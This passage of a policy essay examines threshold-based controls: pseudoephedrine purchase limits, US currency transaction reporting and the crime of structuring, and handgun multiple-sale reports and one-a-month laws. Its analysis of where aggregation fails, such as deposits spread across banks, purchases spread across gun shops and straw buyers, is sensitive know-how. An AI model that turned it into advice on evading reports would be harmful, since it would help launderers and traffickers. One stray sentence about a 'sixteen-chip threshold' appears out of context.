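Producers can also make methamphetamine from other chemicals, which no pharmacy sells. Only 26 of the laboratories that American police seized between 2008 and 2011, about one in 2,000, used this method. In 2013 GAO described methamphetamine made this way as typically half as potent as the drug made from pseudoephedrine.

Mexican producers have since made this the normal method and removed its disadvantage. DEA's *2025 National Drug Threat Assessment* (2025) reports that more than 98% of the seized samples analysed for 2023 were made with some version of it. Average purity was 95.5% in 2023 (DEA, *CY 2023 Annual Methamphetamine Report*, 2025) and 95.2% in 2024 (DEA, *CY 2024 Annual Methamphetamine Report*). Potency now matches purity. Mexico Daily Post's *Trump's land-based drug war intensifies at the border with Mexico* (2026) reports that the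 2026 National Drug Strategy still names Mexico as a source country.

During the change, the price of a pure gram of methamphetamine fell from $152 in 2007 to $66 in 2015, while purity rose from 56% to 92%, according to DEA figures in *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization*. Deaths from overdoses of stimulants other than cocaine, mostly methamphetamine, reached 36,251 in 2023. They fell by about a fifth in the year to October 2024, but nothing suggests that the pharmacy limits contributed.

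Mexican restrictions on pseudoephedrine helped cause the change of method by giving producers a reason to look for other ingredients. Congress had foreseen part of the problem. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Methamphetamine*, the 2005 act limited imports of the ingredients and told the government to work with Mexico against smuggling. Neither measure could do much about a substitute made from different chemicals, mainly from China.

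Home laboratories nevertheless became rare. DEA's *2019 National Drug Threat Assessment* (2019) reported the fewest laboratory seizures in 15 years, and by 2025 the agency was describing a "precipitous decline". It attributes the decline partly to competition from Mexican methamphetamine, which small American producers cannot match in quantity or quality. Cheap imports may therefore have closed more home laboratories than the pharmacy limits did, so it is hard to credit the limits with the recent low numbers.

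### The cost to patients and the end of the prescription rules

For most patients, the federal limits mean queuing at the pharmacy counter, showing identification and having the purchase recorded in a database. The prescription rule was a heavier burden. In Mississippi, sales and dispensing of pseudoephedrine medicine by shops and pharmacies fell 74%, from about 749,000 units in 2009 to 191,000 in 2011. These figures exclude over-the-counter sales at Walmart.

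GAO could not tell how much of the lost volume had been going to patients. Sales of phenylephrine, the decongestant that manufacturers had put on open shelves as a replacement, fell by about 4% over the same period, so patients did not switch to it in large numbers. Many of the missing buyers may have been supplying laboratories. Patients may also have gone without, or already decided that phenylephrine did not work. A federal advisory committee did conclude in 2023 that the tablets are ineffective at the usual dose, and the Food and Drug Administration proposed in 2024 to withdraw its approval of them as an over-the-counter decongestant.

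Doctors in both states reported no great increase in work, partly because patients could get a prescription by telephone. Pharmacy boards received few complaints, but people who go without a cold remedy seldom complain to a pharmacy board, and nobody had surveyed patients after the rules began. The rules cost uninsured patients the most, because they might have to pay for a doctor's appointment to get a cheap box of tablets.

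Oregon and Mississippi dropped the prescription requirement from January 2022. Supporters of repeal argued that home laboratories had almost disappeared, even in states that had never required a prescription, and that the methamphetamine sold in Oregon and Mississippi now came from Mexico. They said the rule caused patients inconvenience and expense for little remaining benefit. Adults in both states can again buy pseudoephedrine from a pharmacist by showing identification, subject to an electronic check and the federal limits.

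## Cash reporting: aggregation rules and the offence of structuring

Several people can each buy cold medicine up to the purchase limit and combine what they bought. American law is stricter about splitting cash transactions. A bank must report cash transactions above $10,000, and a customer who divides a sum to avoid the report commits a federal crime called structuring, even if he earned the money honestly.

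### The currency transaction report

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970, when criminals were increasingly using banks. The act called for reports that would be highly useful to investigators but let the Treasury set the reporting threshold, which it put at $10,000 in a regulation finalized in 1972. According to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), the Treasury has never adjusted the threshold for inflation. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, now runs the system.

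A bank must file a currency transaction report when one person's cash transactions add up to more than $10,000 in a day. Casinos and money services businesses, such as firms that cash cheques or send money abroad, have the same duty. Staff record the name, address and taxpayer number of the person who brings or collects the cash, and of anyone that person is acting for. The 57-field form goes to a FinCEN database, where investigators look up names. A filing does not imply suspicion, and the transaction goes ahead.

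Institutions filed 20.9 million currency transaction reports in the 2023 fiscal year. Banks may exempt some customers, including government bodies, companies listed on the main stock exchanges and certain other businesses, but they rarely do. Few customers could qualify as listed companies, since the two biggest exchanges list only about 6,000 and the reports for 2023 named nearly 11 million business customers. Representatives of larger banks told GAO that exempting a customer takes more time and carries more legal risk than filing the reports.

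### What a bank adds together

The Treasury added an aggregation rule in 1987 to counter customers who split their transactions. The current text is eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, in the government's online edition of its regulations. It treats all of a bank's domestic branches as one institution. The bank must add up the day's cash transactions if it knows that they are "by or on behalf of any person". It keeps one total for cash coming in and another for cash going out, and it reports if either passes $10,000. Deposits made at night, at a weekend or on a holiday count towards the next business day. (Casinos follow a separate rule.)

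| One person's cash transactions | Report due? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $6,000 deposited at each of two branches of one bank on Monday | Yes | Branches count as one bank |
| $6,000 left in the night safe on Saturday, $6,000 deposited on Monday | Yes | Saturday's cash counts as Monday's |
| $7,000 deposited and $6,000 withdrawn on Monday | No | Cash in and cash out have separate totals |
| $6,000 deposited on Monday and $6,000 on Tuesday | No | The total starts again each business day |
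| $6,000 deposited at each of two banks on Monday | No | Each bank counts only its own transactions |

Even where the table shows "yes", the bank owes a report only if it knows that the same person is behind both deposits.

Because the rule covers transactions "by or on behalf of" a person, the bank must total cash both by who carries it and by whose money it is. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) gives the example of a man who deposits $5,000 into his own account and, later the same day, $6,000 into his employer's. If the bank knows of both deposits, it must report the $11,000 total because the same person made them, even though the money has two owners.

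### Two companies with one owner

A business owner could try to stay below the cash reporting threshold by setting up several companies, each with its own account, much as the painter in the first section put some of her solvent in her brother's name. FinCEN presumes that separately incorporated companies are independent, so a bank should not add their deposits together merely because they have the same owner. The bank can set that presumption aside if it has evidence that the companies operate as one, such as shared staff and premises, or repeated payments from one company's account for another's bills or the owner's personal expenses.

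In a FinCEN example, Company A and Company B share an owner and address and continually mix their funds, so the bank has concluded that they are not independent. One day an employee of Company A deposits $6,000 in its account, and an employee of Company B deposits $5,000 in Company B's account. The bank must file a report for $11,000 that lists both companies.

If the companies had been independent, the bank would not have had to report the deposits, since neither exceeds $10,000. But if the bank had known that a single employee brought in both deposits, it would have had to report them, for the same reason as with the man with two accounts. Once a bank decides that two companies are really one, it should add up their transactions from then on.

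The guidance contains no formula for this decision. It relies on what a bank learns in the ordinary course of business, so a bank doesn't have to investigate its customers' company structures. That keeps compliance costs fairly low, but an owner who gives each company its own address, staff and bank will probably get a separate $10,000 threshold for each.

### How much a bank knows

Because the duty depends on knowledge, a bank that asks fewer questions may have less to report. GAO found that banks interpreted the rule differently. Some recorded who carried the cash in every transaction, others did so starting at a low amount, such as $500, and three large banks did not collect this information for transactions below $10,000. If a courier made three deposits of $4,000 for three unrelated firms, a bank that recorded every carrier could see that one person had brought in $12,000, while one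 of the three large banks might not.

FinCEN allows for such gaps. A bank can tick a box marked "aggregate transactions" instead of naming the people who brought the cash, provided it identified none of them, each transaction was below $10,000 and at least one was made with a teller.

Aggregation can also produce reports that are too large to be useful. One large bank described reports with more than 750 parties, which it splits by region. Officials at two federal agencies told GAO that very large reports may combine unrelated transactions, so investigators struggle to trace the money. Agencies opened 52% of the reports with more than 50 parties in 2023, compared with 2.3% of all reports, but GAO thinks this may only be because reports with more names turn up in more searches.

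### Splitting before 1986

The 1972 regulation required the bank, but not the customer, to report, although the Bank Secrecy Act allowed the Treasury to require reports from both. A launderer could therefore send couriers from bank to bank with $9,000 each, and no bank had to report anything. Police called this "smurfing", a term that much later spread to purchases of cold medicine.

Prosecutors tried to use more general laws. In a 1983 case, a man had bought about 21 cashier's cheques, which a bank sells and guarantees, for roughly $185,200 in total. Each was for less than $10,000, and he had used various names, some of them false. The government charged him with concealing facts from federal officials. He argued that he had no legal duty to report his cash transactions, but the federal appeal court in Atlanta disagreed. Other appeal courts accepted similar arguments in the following years,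 so whether splitting was a crime depended partly on where the customer did it.

Congress settled the question by banning structuring in the Money Laundering Control Act of 1986. The ban is now section 5324 of Title 31 of the United States Code, and eCFR's *§ 1010.314 Structured transactions* repeats it for banks' customers. Nobody may cause a bank to omit a required report or file a false or incomplete one, and nobody may structure a transaction, or help someone else to, "with one or more domestic financial institutions". These acts are banned only when done to evade the reporting rules.

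A Senate report of the time gave the example of someone with $18,000 in cash who buys two $9,000 cashier's cheques, either at two banks or on two days, so that no bank will report the purchase. The Treasury's definition of structuring accordingly covers cash transactions of any amount, at one or more institutions, on one or more days, even if the cash never exceeds $10,000 at any single bank on any single day.

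The offence of structuring covers cases that the aggregation rule misses. In the table above, no bank has to report $6,000 deposited on Monday and $6,000 on Tuesday, or $6,000 deposited at each of two banks. Either would be a crime if the customer had $12,000 and split it to avoid a report. A shopkeeper who deposits $6,000 every day because that is what she takes in a day breaks no law. Her deposit records may look identical to those of someone who is structuring, so prosecutors need evidence of purpose, which a numerical threshold was supposed to make unnecessary. Some proposals would nevertheless extend the idea to customers who split up their use of cloud computing.

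### Ratzlaf and the reply from Congress

In *Ratzlaf et ux. v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how much a customer must know to be guilty of structuring. Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 debt playing blackjack at a Nevada casino in October 1988 and came back a week later with $100,000 in cash. An official told him that the casino would have to report a cash payment above $10,000 but could take a cashier's cheque without reporting it. The casino lent him a limousine and sent an employee with him to local banks.

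Ratzlaf bought cheques for $9,500 each at a series of banks and used them to pay off $76,000. At some banks he and his wife asked for a cheque each, but cancelled when staff told them that the bank would have to report this. The bank's duty to add up the day's transactions thus stopped the Ratzlafs from splitting the money within one bank, but they could avoid it by going to another. A few weeks later he gave cash to three other people to buy more cheques for him, much as a straw buyer buys guns for someone else.

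Ratzlaf admitted that he knew about the banks' reporting duty and had split the money to avoid it, but argued that he had not known splitting was itself illegal. The law punished only a person "willfully violating" the ban. The trial judge told the jury that Ratzlaf's ignorance of the ban did not matter, and the jury convicted him. The appeal court upheld the conviction, in line with nine other federal appeal courts; only one had disagreed.

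In January 1994 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the majority that the ban already required a purpose of evading the reports, so the word "willfully" had to require something more, which was knowledge that structuring was unlawful. She also argued that people don't always split cash for bad reasons. A small trader might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once a week, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Other people might fear that the reports would attract burglars, or want to keep money secret from a former spouse. In an 1873 case, the court had accepted that a man did nothing illegal when he paid a $20 debt with two $10 cheques to avoid a two-cent stamp duty.

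Justice Harry Blackmun replied for the minority that ignorance of the law is generally no excuse. He argued that anyone who splits cash to avoid a report has fair warning, because he knows that the government regulates large cash transactions. Blackmun also thought that dividing tens of thousands of dollars to defeat a reporting rule was hardly innocent, and that the decision would make most prosecutions difficult or impossible. Ginsburg answered that juries can infer knowledge from conduct, as they do in prosecutions for other reporting crimes.

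Customers had some excuse for not knowing about the ban on structuring. In 1988 the Treasury proposed that banks tell their customers about it, but withdrew the proposal the next year. A bank clerk might therefore explain the report without mentioning that avoiding it was a crime.

Congress overturned *Ratzlaf v. United States* in September 1994, eight months after the Supreme Court decided it. The Money Laundering Suppression Act gave structuring its own penalty clause, without the word "willfully". Prosecutors must still prove that the defendant knew about the bank's duty to report and meant to evade it, but not that he knew structuring was a crime. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the structuring accompanies another crime or is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. Congress's quick response suggests that the dissenting justices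 had understood what it wanted. Under the new law, the small trader in Justice Ginsburg's example, who was avoiding a tax audit on money she had earned, is committing a felony.

### Reports on amounts below the threshold

Banks also file suspicious activity reports, which Congress authorised in 1992. A bank must file one when it suspects a crime, generally if the transactions add up to $5,000 or more. For money services businesses, the threshold is $2,000. A pattern of deposits just under $10,000 is one reason for suspicion, so a customer who deposits $9,500 on three successive days avoids currency transaction reports but may prompt a suspicious activity report. The bank describes in the report what looked wrong and is not allowed to tell the customer that it has filed one.

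A criminal who splits his cash to avoid a currency transaction report gains little if bank staff file a suspicious activity report on him instead. Suspicious activity reports are fewer, and they identify him as a suspect from the start. According to the House Financial Services Committee (2026), institutions filed about 4.8 million of them in 2025, compared with about 21.5 million currency transaction reports. Many law enforcement officials told GAO that one of the threshold's main benefits is that it pushes criminals into behaviour that is easier to notice. Institutions reported more than 900,000 instances of structuring in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023, and agencies opened such reports more than 450,000 times a year.

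Much of this reporting probably leads to no follow-up by law enforcement. The House committee's letter cites a 2018 bank-industry study in which 4% of suspicious activity reports led to follow-up inquiries. Banks have good reason to report too much, since regulators can punish them for missing a suspicious pattern.

The system is weakest when a customer uses several banks. No shared system like the electronic log for cold medicine adds up cash deposits below $10,000 at different banks. If each bank receives one ordinary deposit of $6,000, there may be no report, and investigators would have to learn of the money another way.

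The Treasury can also lower the reporting threshold in particular areas. An order in effect from 7 March 2026, and due to end on 2 September, required money services businesses in listed counties and postal areas along the south-west border to report each cash transaction between $1,000 and $10,000 and check the customer's identity.

### Seizures from people who earned the money lawfully

The 1986 act let the government use civil forfeiture, a lawsuit against the money itself, to confiscate money involved in structuring without convicting the owner. As the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Ratzlaf*, Congress did not require wilfulness for these confiscations. So even in 1994, a person who could not be convicted because they had not acted wilfully might still lose the cash.

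The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) used this power against small businesses. In 2013 it seized about $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who had run a cash-only Mexican restaurant in Iowa for decades and kept her deposits under $10,000. She said she was following her mother's advice on how to save the bank paperwork. That year it also seized about $35,000 from the Dehko family's grocery shop in Michigan. The family's insurance covered cash losses only up to $10,000, so they went to the bank before the shop held more than that. The government eventually dropped both cases.

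The Dehkos' motive had nothing to do with reports, so they had committed no offence. Hinders's explanation comes closer to describing one, because avoiding the paperwork means avoiding the report, though she had nothing to hide. An agent could not have told either business from a drug dealer's by bank records alone.

Bank staff can even give a customer the knowledge that the offence requires. Many bank and credit union representatives told GAO that some customers who are uncomfortable giving personal information cancel a large transaction or divide it up. The bank then has to file a suspicious activity report on someone who may only have wanted privacy. Other people avoid banks altogether. In a 2021 federal survey, privacy was the third most common reason people without a bank account gave for not having one.

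In 2017 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the IRS, published a review of 278 structuring investigations from the early 2010s. In 91% of them, the people and businesses had obtained the money legally. Agents had mostly seized the money before interviewing the owners. The review counted 231 cases in which the government had seized and kept legally earned money, $17.1 million in all. The inspector general's staff heard one explanation that the Justice Department had encouraged "quick hits", meaning seizures that officials could settle quickly, over slower investigations into drugs or money laundering.

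By then the IRS had changed its policy. In October 2014 it announced that it would stop seizing legally earned money in cases that involved only structuring, except in unusual circumstances. The Justice Department adopted a similar policy in March 2015.

Congress turned the policy into law with the Taxpayer First Act of July 2019. The IRS may now seize money for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or the owner split it to conceal some other crime. The IRS must notify the owner within 30 days. If the owner asks for a hearing, the IRS must return the money unless a judge promptly finds probable cause to keep it.

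These limits apply only to the IRS, and Congress left the crime itself unchanged. A person who splits legally earned cash to avoid a report can still go to prison, although the IRS can no longer take the cash.

### What inflation did to $10,000

In 1972, $10,000 was nearly a year's income for a typical American family. GAO calculated that this was equivalent to about $72,880 in 2023. Inflation had cut the threshold's real value by 86% without any official deciding to lower it.

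The rule first covered large and unusual sums, but it now covers the weekly takings of many corner shops. The number of reports rose 62%, from 12.9 million in the 2002 fiscal year to 20.9 million in 2023. Inflation is probably not the only cause, since automated systems have become better at finding transactions to add together. But if the threshold had kept pace with prices, institutions would have filed at least 90% fewer reports in every year since 2014. Even a threshold of $20,000 would have removed 65% of the reports in 2023.

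The sixteen-chip threshold would drift in the opposite direction and become looser with time, because training methods improve.

Law enforcement agencies open few of the reports. Institutions filed more than 167 million from 2014 to 2023, and agencies opened about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's search system in that period. Several agencies also copy the reports into their own computers. Counting both sources, GAO found that in 2023 agencies opened fewer than 3% of the reports filed over the ten years. Even among reports filed in 2014, which had been available longest, agencies had opened only 7.6% by the end of 2023.

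These figures are only a rough measure of use. They can miss reports that an investigator reads only as summaries on the search screen, which the system does not record, and they can include reports that he downloads, up to 5,000 at once, but never reads. A search that finds nothing can also be informative, for example about whether a bank is filing the reports it should. Even so, the error would have to be very large for the true share to be a majority rather than 5%.

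Estimates of the cost vary even more. FinCEN estimated that each report takes about eight minutes, which GAO converts to about $3.40. Some bank and credit union representatives thought that reasonable, but others gave figures from $10 to $81, partly because managers and compliance staff review the forms. For the 20.9 million reports filed in 2023, the total would be between about $71 million and $1.7 billion. The banks have an interest in a high figure, and only 13 banks and credit unions were interviewed.

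### The IRS defends the threshold

The IRS's criminal investigators objected to GAO's suggestion that the Treasury could raise the threshold without making the reports less valuable, arguing that a higher threshold would seriously harm their work. In February 2026 they published figures to support the current threshold. According to the IRS (2026), the main subject appeared in a currency transaction report in 66.8% of the investigations it opened in the 2025 fiscal year. In nearly half of all the investigations, the subject had a report for less than $20,000, and the median amounts in the reports that investigators used were between $12,000 and $12,543.

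The two sets of figures are compatible. Reports far outnumber investigations, so most investigations can involve a report even if agencies never open most reports. The disagreement is about what would be lost without the small reports, and the IRS figures do not settle that. A person who runs a cash business is likely to have reports on file and is also the kind of taxpayer the IRS tends to investigate, so finding a report does not show that it helped. Some subjects with a small report will also have a larger one that would still be filed under a higher threshold.

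The median of about $12,000 is weaker evidence than it looks, because 65% of all reports in 2023 were for $20,000 or less, so a random selection would also have a low median. GAO found that agencies were only somewhat more likely to open larger reports. They opened about 2.2% of those under $50,000 and 3.4% of those above it.

Few investigations begin with a currency transaction report. The IRS attributed about 35 cases a year to these reports from 2020 to 2022, although it attributed 11.7% of its 2025 investigations to bank filings of some kind. Investigators more often consult the reports in cases already under way. In GAO's survey, an estimated 91% of law enforcement agencies considered them important, and 76% expected a higher threshold to hurt their ability to fight crime. But 90% could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64% could have done so about as efficiently.

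One IRS figure does support the aggregation rule. Of the investigations whose main subject had a currency transaction report, 89.1% included at least one report in which the bank had added smaller transactions together. Without the 1987 rule, many of those people might never have appeared in the database, though any busy shop that makes two deposits a day would also trigger such reports.

GAO's argument that the system collects far more reports than anyone uses is stronger than the IRS's defence of small reports. The IRS has shown that its investigators find small reports in their cases, but not how many cases they would have lost without them. Exempting more low-risk businesses would also cut the number of reports without changing the threshold. Agencies opened about 1.5% of the reports that involved petrol stations, compared with nearly 10% of recent reports from money services businesses.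 IRS investigators told GAO that they would support exempting more cash businesses that banks consider low-risk, such as well-established restaurants.

### Plans to raise the threshold

The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 required the Treasury to review the cash reporting threshold and report to Congress by January 2022. The Treasury had not issued its report by July 2024. In December 2024, FinCEN agreed with GAO's recommendation to reduce the number of unused reports.

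The Streamline Act, which senators introduced in October 2025, would raise the cash reporting threshold to $30,000 and require the Treasury to adjust it for inflation every five years, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025). It would also raise the thresholds for reporting suspicious activity from $2,000 to $3,000 and from $5,000 to $10,000.

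A House bill would likewise raise the reporting threshold to $30,000. Its sponsor, Rep. Loudermilk, expects it to reduce the burden on banks and credit unions by 60% to 80%. That is plausible for the number of forms, since a $20,000 threshold would have removed 65% of them in 2023, but banks would still have to monitor smaller transactions. In 1972 money, $30,000 is about $4,100, so the new threshold would still be much stricter than the original. The committee sent its version, U.S. Congress' *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026), to the full House on 19 March 2026.

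The Treasury could make the change without Congress, since it set the number by regulation. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed new rules for banks' anti-money-laundering programmes but left the thresholds alone. In June the chairmen of the House Financial Services Committee and one of its subcommittees wrote that they were "deeply disappointed" by the omission. *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026) reported that FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, told lawmakers in July that the Treasury's most senior officials were discussing the thresholds. However, according to Debevoise's *Treasury’s 2026 Regulatory Plan* (2026), the regulatory agenda the government released that month listed no action on them.

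Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then told lawmakers that his department was working on a different approach, with higher thresholds that would take account of how long a bank has known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026), published in September. This would spare long-standing businesses, which probably account for many useless reports. It would also make an old account more valuable to a launderer, who might pay its owner to deposit cash for him.

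In November FinCEN withdrew a separate proposal to lower the threshold for collecting information on cross-border transfers (Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*). In early December 2026 the threshold for cash reports was still $10,000, and the Treasury had apparently not published a proposal to change it. The pending bills will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

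## Handguns: one-a-month laws and multiple sale reports

Federal law allows a customer to buy several handguns at once but requires the dealer to report the sale, while a few states forbid such purchases. Officials worry about bulk buying because traffickers often send someone with a clean record to buy several guns from a licensed shop, then resell them to people who would fail a background check. Buying one handgun at each of two shops to avoid the report usually isn't a federal crime, although dividing cash between two banks to avoid a report is.

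### The federal report

The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) licenses American gun dealers. Under ATF's *Reporting multiple sales or other disposition of pistols and revolvers*, a dealer must file a report after selling the same unlicensed person two or more handguns at once or within five consecutive business days. The report is due by the close of business on the day of the second sale. One copy goes to ATF and another to the state or local police. The sale remains lawful regardless of how many handguns are sold.

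ATF first required these reports by regulation, and Congress wrote the requirement into law in the Firearms Owners' Protection Act of 1986, according to *Rationing Handgun Purchasing Rights* (1999) by NRA-ILA, the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association. The Brady Act of 1993 also required a copy for state or local police, who had to destroy it within 20 days unless the buyer was barred from owning guns.

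Whether two purchases fall within five business days depends on which days the shop is open. Nelson advises dealers in *Timely Submission of Multiple Handgun Sales Reports* that only days when their premises are open count. If a shop opens Monday to Saturday, a customer who buys one handgun on Monday and another on Saturday avoids the report, because Saturday is the sixth business day. If a shop opens only at weekends, purchases two weeks apart can fall within the five days.

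The table compares the federal report with a state law that allows one handgun in any 30 days.

| Handguns one person buys | Federal report? | Lawful under a one-in-30-days limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Two at one shop on Monday | Yes | No |
| One on Monday and one on Saturday, at a shop open Monday to Saturday | No | No |
| One at each of five shops on Monday | No | No |
| One on 1 March and one on 1 April | No | Yes |

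In July 2011 ATF extended the reports to some rifles because it believed Mexican drug gangs were getting weapons from American shops near the border. It ordered dealers and pawnbrokers in Arizona, California, New Mexico and Texas to report anyone who bought two or more semi-automatic rifles in any period of five business days. The order covered rifles that take a detachable magazine and have a calibre above .22.

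The National Shooting Sports Foundation, the gun industry's trade association, and some dealers sued, arguing that Congress had required reports only for handguns and that ATF was creating a gun register, which Congress had banned. In May 2013 the federal appeal court in Washington ruled for ATF, finding that a separate clause of the law lets the agency demand sales information from dealers by letter. The court also found that an order sent to about 7% of the country's dealers, and covering few of their sales, was far from a national register. Appeal courts in New Orleans and Denver upheld the order too.

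The rifle rule still applied in the same four states in March 2023, according to *Multiple Sale Reports* (2023), a guide from FastBound, which sells record-keeping software to dealers.

### Why nobody adds up purchases across shops

The federal report covers only sales by a single dealer, since each dealer knows only his own sales. The electronic log for cold medicine avoids this problem by pooling pharmacies' records, but Congress has ruled that out for guns. The 1986 act forbids ATF to make dealers send their sales records to a central government office, or to set up any system for registering guns or their owners. Supporters of the ban feared that a government with a list of owners could use it to confiscate guns. The FBI, which runs background checks for dealers in most states, must destroy the identifying details of an approved buyer within 24 hours.

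When police recover a gun, ATF therefore has to ask the manufacturer which wholesaler received it, then ask the wholesaler which shop did. The shop's form names the first buyer. The trail often stops there because, as ATF notes, federal law requires no record of a sale between two private owners. *Crime Gun Risk Factors* (Koper 2007), a criminologist's report to the US Justice Department, gives an estimate from the 1990s that such sales made up 30% to 40% of the total.

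A state with its own sales records can count a buyer's purchases across dealers itself. California's justice department receives every application to buy a gun from a dealer. While the state limited purchases, the department told a dealer when the buyer had already applied elsewhere in the past 30 days, and the dealer had to refuse delivery.

### The state limits

South Carolina passed the first modern limit in 1975. According to NRA-ILA, legislators acted after a television report named the state as the main source of handguns used in crime in New York City.

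| Place | Limit | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina | One handgun in 30 days, from 1975 | The legislature repealed it in 2004 |
| Virginia | One handgun in 30 days, from July 1993 | The legislature repealed it in 2012 and restored it in 2020 |
| Maryland | One handgun or listed military-style rifle in 30 days, from October 1996 | Still in force in 2025 |
| California | One handgun in 30 days, under a 1999 law; all firearms by 2024 | A federal appeal court struck it down in June 2025 |
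| New Jersey | One handgun in 30 days, from 2010 | A challenge is before a federal court |
| New York City | One handgun in 90 days | A challenge is before a federal court |

New Jersey also requires a separate permit for each handgun and allows only one purchase "within any 30-day period", according to the statute quoted in NRA-ILA's *NRA Files Legal Challenge to New Jersey's "One-Gun-A-Month" Law* (2025). Officials can therefore count purchases using the permits.

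One-a-month limits are a problem for collectors, who may want to buy a matched pair or a dead collector's whole collection. Virginia let buyers apply to the state police for approval of a bulk purchase. Maryland lets collectors register for an exemption, and New Jersey exempts some collectors and competitive shooters. California's exemptions also covered police forces, security companies, film studios and people replacing a lost or stolen gun.

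Private sales were a larger gap. Virginia did not count them, and California began to do so only in January 2025, so a buyer who had used up his allowance at a shop could get a second gun from a private owner. The version of the law that Virginia restored in 2020 also exempted anyone with a state concealed-handgun permit.

State limits on handguns are harder to evade by crossing a state border than state limits on cold medicine. Oregon residents could drive to Washington for pseudoephedrine, but federal law makes it a felony for a dealer to hand a handgun directly to someone who lives in another state. A dealer in the buyer's home state has to complete the sale. *Handgun Licensing and Registration* (2000), by the Violence Policy Center, which favours gun control, calls the result a "virtual ban" on interstate handgun sales to private individuals. A New York trafficker who wanted handguns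 from Virginia shops generally needed a Virginia resident to buy them.

### Where crime guns came from before and after Virginia's law

The best-known evaluation of a one-a-month law is Weil and Knox's *Effects of limiting handgun purchases on interstate transfer of firearms* (1996), which studied the law that Virginia brought into effect in July 1993. It used ATF trace records for 14,606 guns that were bought between September 1989 and March 1995 and that police later recovered in criminal investigations. It compared how often guns bought before and after the law took effect came from Virginia rather than another south-eastern state.

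| Where police recovered the guns | Virginia's share, bought before the law | Virginia's share, bought after the law | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the United States | 27% of 11,876 | 19% of 2,730 | 0.64 |
| New York, New Jersey, Connecticut, Rhode Island and Massachusetts | 34.8% of 3,169 | 15.5% of 919 | 0.34 |

The odds ratio compares the number of Virginia guns per gun from the other states before and after the law. Among guns recovered in the five north-eastern states, 1,103 came from Virginia and 2,066 from elsewhere before the law, or 0.53 Virginia guns for each gun from elsewhere. After the law, the counts were 142 and 777, a ratio of 0.18. Dividing 0.18 by 0.53 gives an odds ratio of 0.34.

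The drop was concentrated in the five north-eastern states, where traffickers would be expected to sell because strict gun laws made a smuggled handgun worth more. If the north-eastern guns are subtracted from the national totals, Virginia's share of the rest fell only from 24% to 21%. A general fall in Virginia's gun sales would not explain this uneven pattern.

The study shows that Virginia became a less important source, but not that criminals in New York had fewer guns. If traffickers had replaced every Virginia gun with one from Georgia, Virginia's share would still have fallen. If they had replaced none, the law would have cut the total by 23%, because without it the 777 later guns from other states would have come with about 415 from Virginia instead of 142. The data fit both cases and anything between them. The study also has no measure of shootings or robberies.

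Traced guns are not a random sample, because police decided which ones to trace. Guns bought after the law also had less time to reach a crime scene, so those that were traced include more that moved quickly from shop to criminal. The Brady Act, which introduced background checks in much of the South in February 1994, probably doesn't explain the result. Virginia already had checks, and making guns harder to buy in neighbouring states should have raised its share. Weil worked for the Center to Prevent Handgun Violence, a group that campaigned for gun control, but the north-eastern drop is so large that chance or a slight bias is unlikely to explain it.

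### Are guns from multiple sales more likely to reach criminals?

Maryland police kept records of handgun sales, so Koper could follow guns forward from their sale instead of tracing them back from crimes. A study of crime guns alone cannot show how many similar guns were never misused.

*Purchase of Multiple Firearms as a Risk Factor for Criminal Gun Use* (Koper 2005) matched 180,246 sales from 1990 to 1996 with ATF gun traces. About a quarter of the guns that police recovered came from multiple sales. These guns were also roughly 25% more likely than guns sold singly to turn up in neighbouring jurisdictions, mainly Washington, D.C., which had strict gun laws.

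The 2007 study extended the data to 235,011 handguns sold by October 1999 and accounted for the buyer, the dealer and the type of gun. Guns from multiple sales were up to 64% more likely to be used in crime. The difference was largest for guns that went from Maryland into Washington and for guns that police found with someone other than the registered buyer, the cases that look most like trafficking.

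Bulk buying is thus a real but weak sign of criminal purpose. Washington police had a 1.4% chance of recovering a handgun within five years of its sale in the city's Maryland suburbs. For handguns bought in bulk, a 64% higher risk means a 2.3% chance, so police did not recover about 98 in 100 of these guns in that time. Police do not find every gun that criminals use, so the true risk is higher, but most people who buy two handguns at once are not arming criminals.

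About three-quarters of the recovered guns came from single sales, which a one-a-month law allows. If a typical multiple sale was two guns, the buyer could still have bought one immediately and the other a month later. Koper found some support for one-a-month laws in the results, but wrote that the study did not address whether they reduce gun crime. He was more confident that the federal reports were prudent and that police should follow them up.

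A more recent study by researchers at the University of California, Davis, used more than 8 million California gun transactions from 1996 to 2021 (UC Davis Health, 2024). It covered only legal purchases in the state's database. The researchers singled out people who bought a dozen or more guns in a year (The Trace, 2024). A limit of one gun in any 30 days allows 13 in a year, so a buyer could reach that level lawfully.

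### Straw buyers

A straw buyer can pass the background check and buys guns for someone else, often a person who cannot pass it. Nearly half of ATF's trafficking investigations between July 1996 and December 1998 involved straw buyers, according to figures Koper cites. These cases involved an average of 37 guns each.

With a one-a-month limit, a single buyer would need three years to acquire 37 handguns. A trafficker could instead recruit 37 people for one purchase each, or seven people for about five months. That costs more and gives him more accomplices who might talk to the police. But it also hides the operation better, because dealers have no multiple sales to report. If police later trace a few of the guns, they find several people who each bought one or two. Some police officers complained of a similar effect from the cold-medicine log, which removed the illegal purchases they had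 used to identify suspects.

In the Maryland data, guns that women bought were up to 57% more likely to turn up in crime, although women commit less gun crime than men. Koper took this as a sign that some women were buying for boyfriends or others who could not buy guns themselves. In a survey of young people in custody in four states, a third had at some point asked someone to buy a gun for them at a shop.

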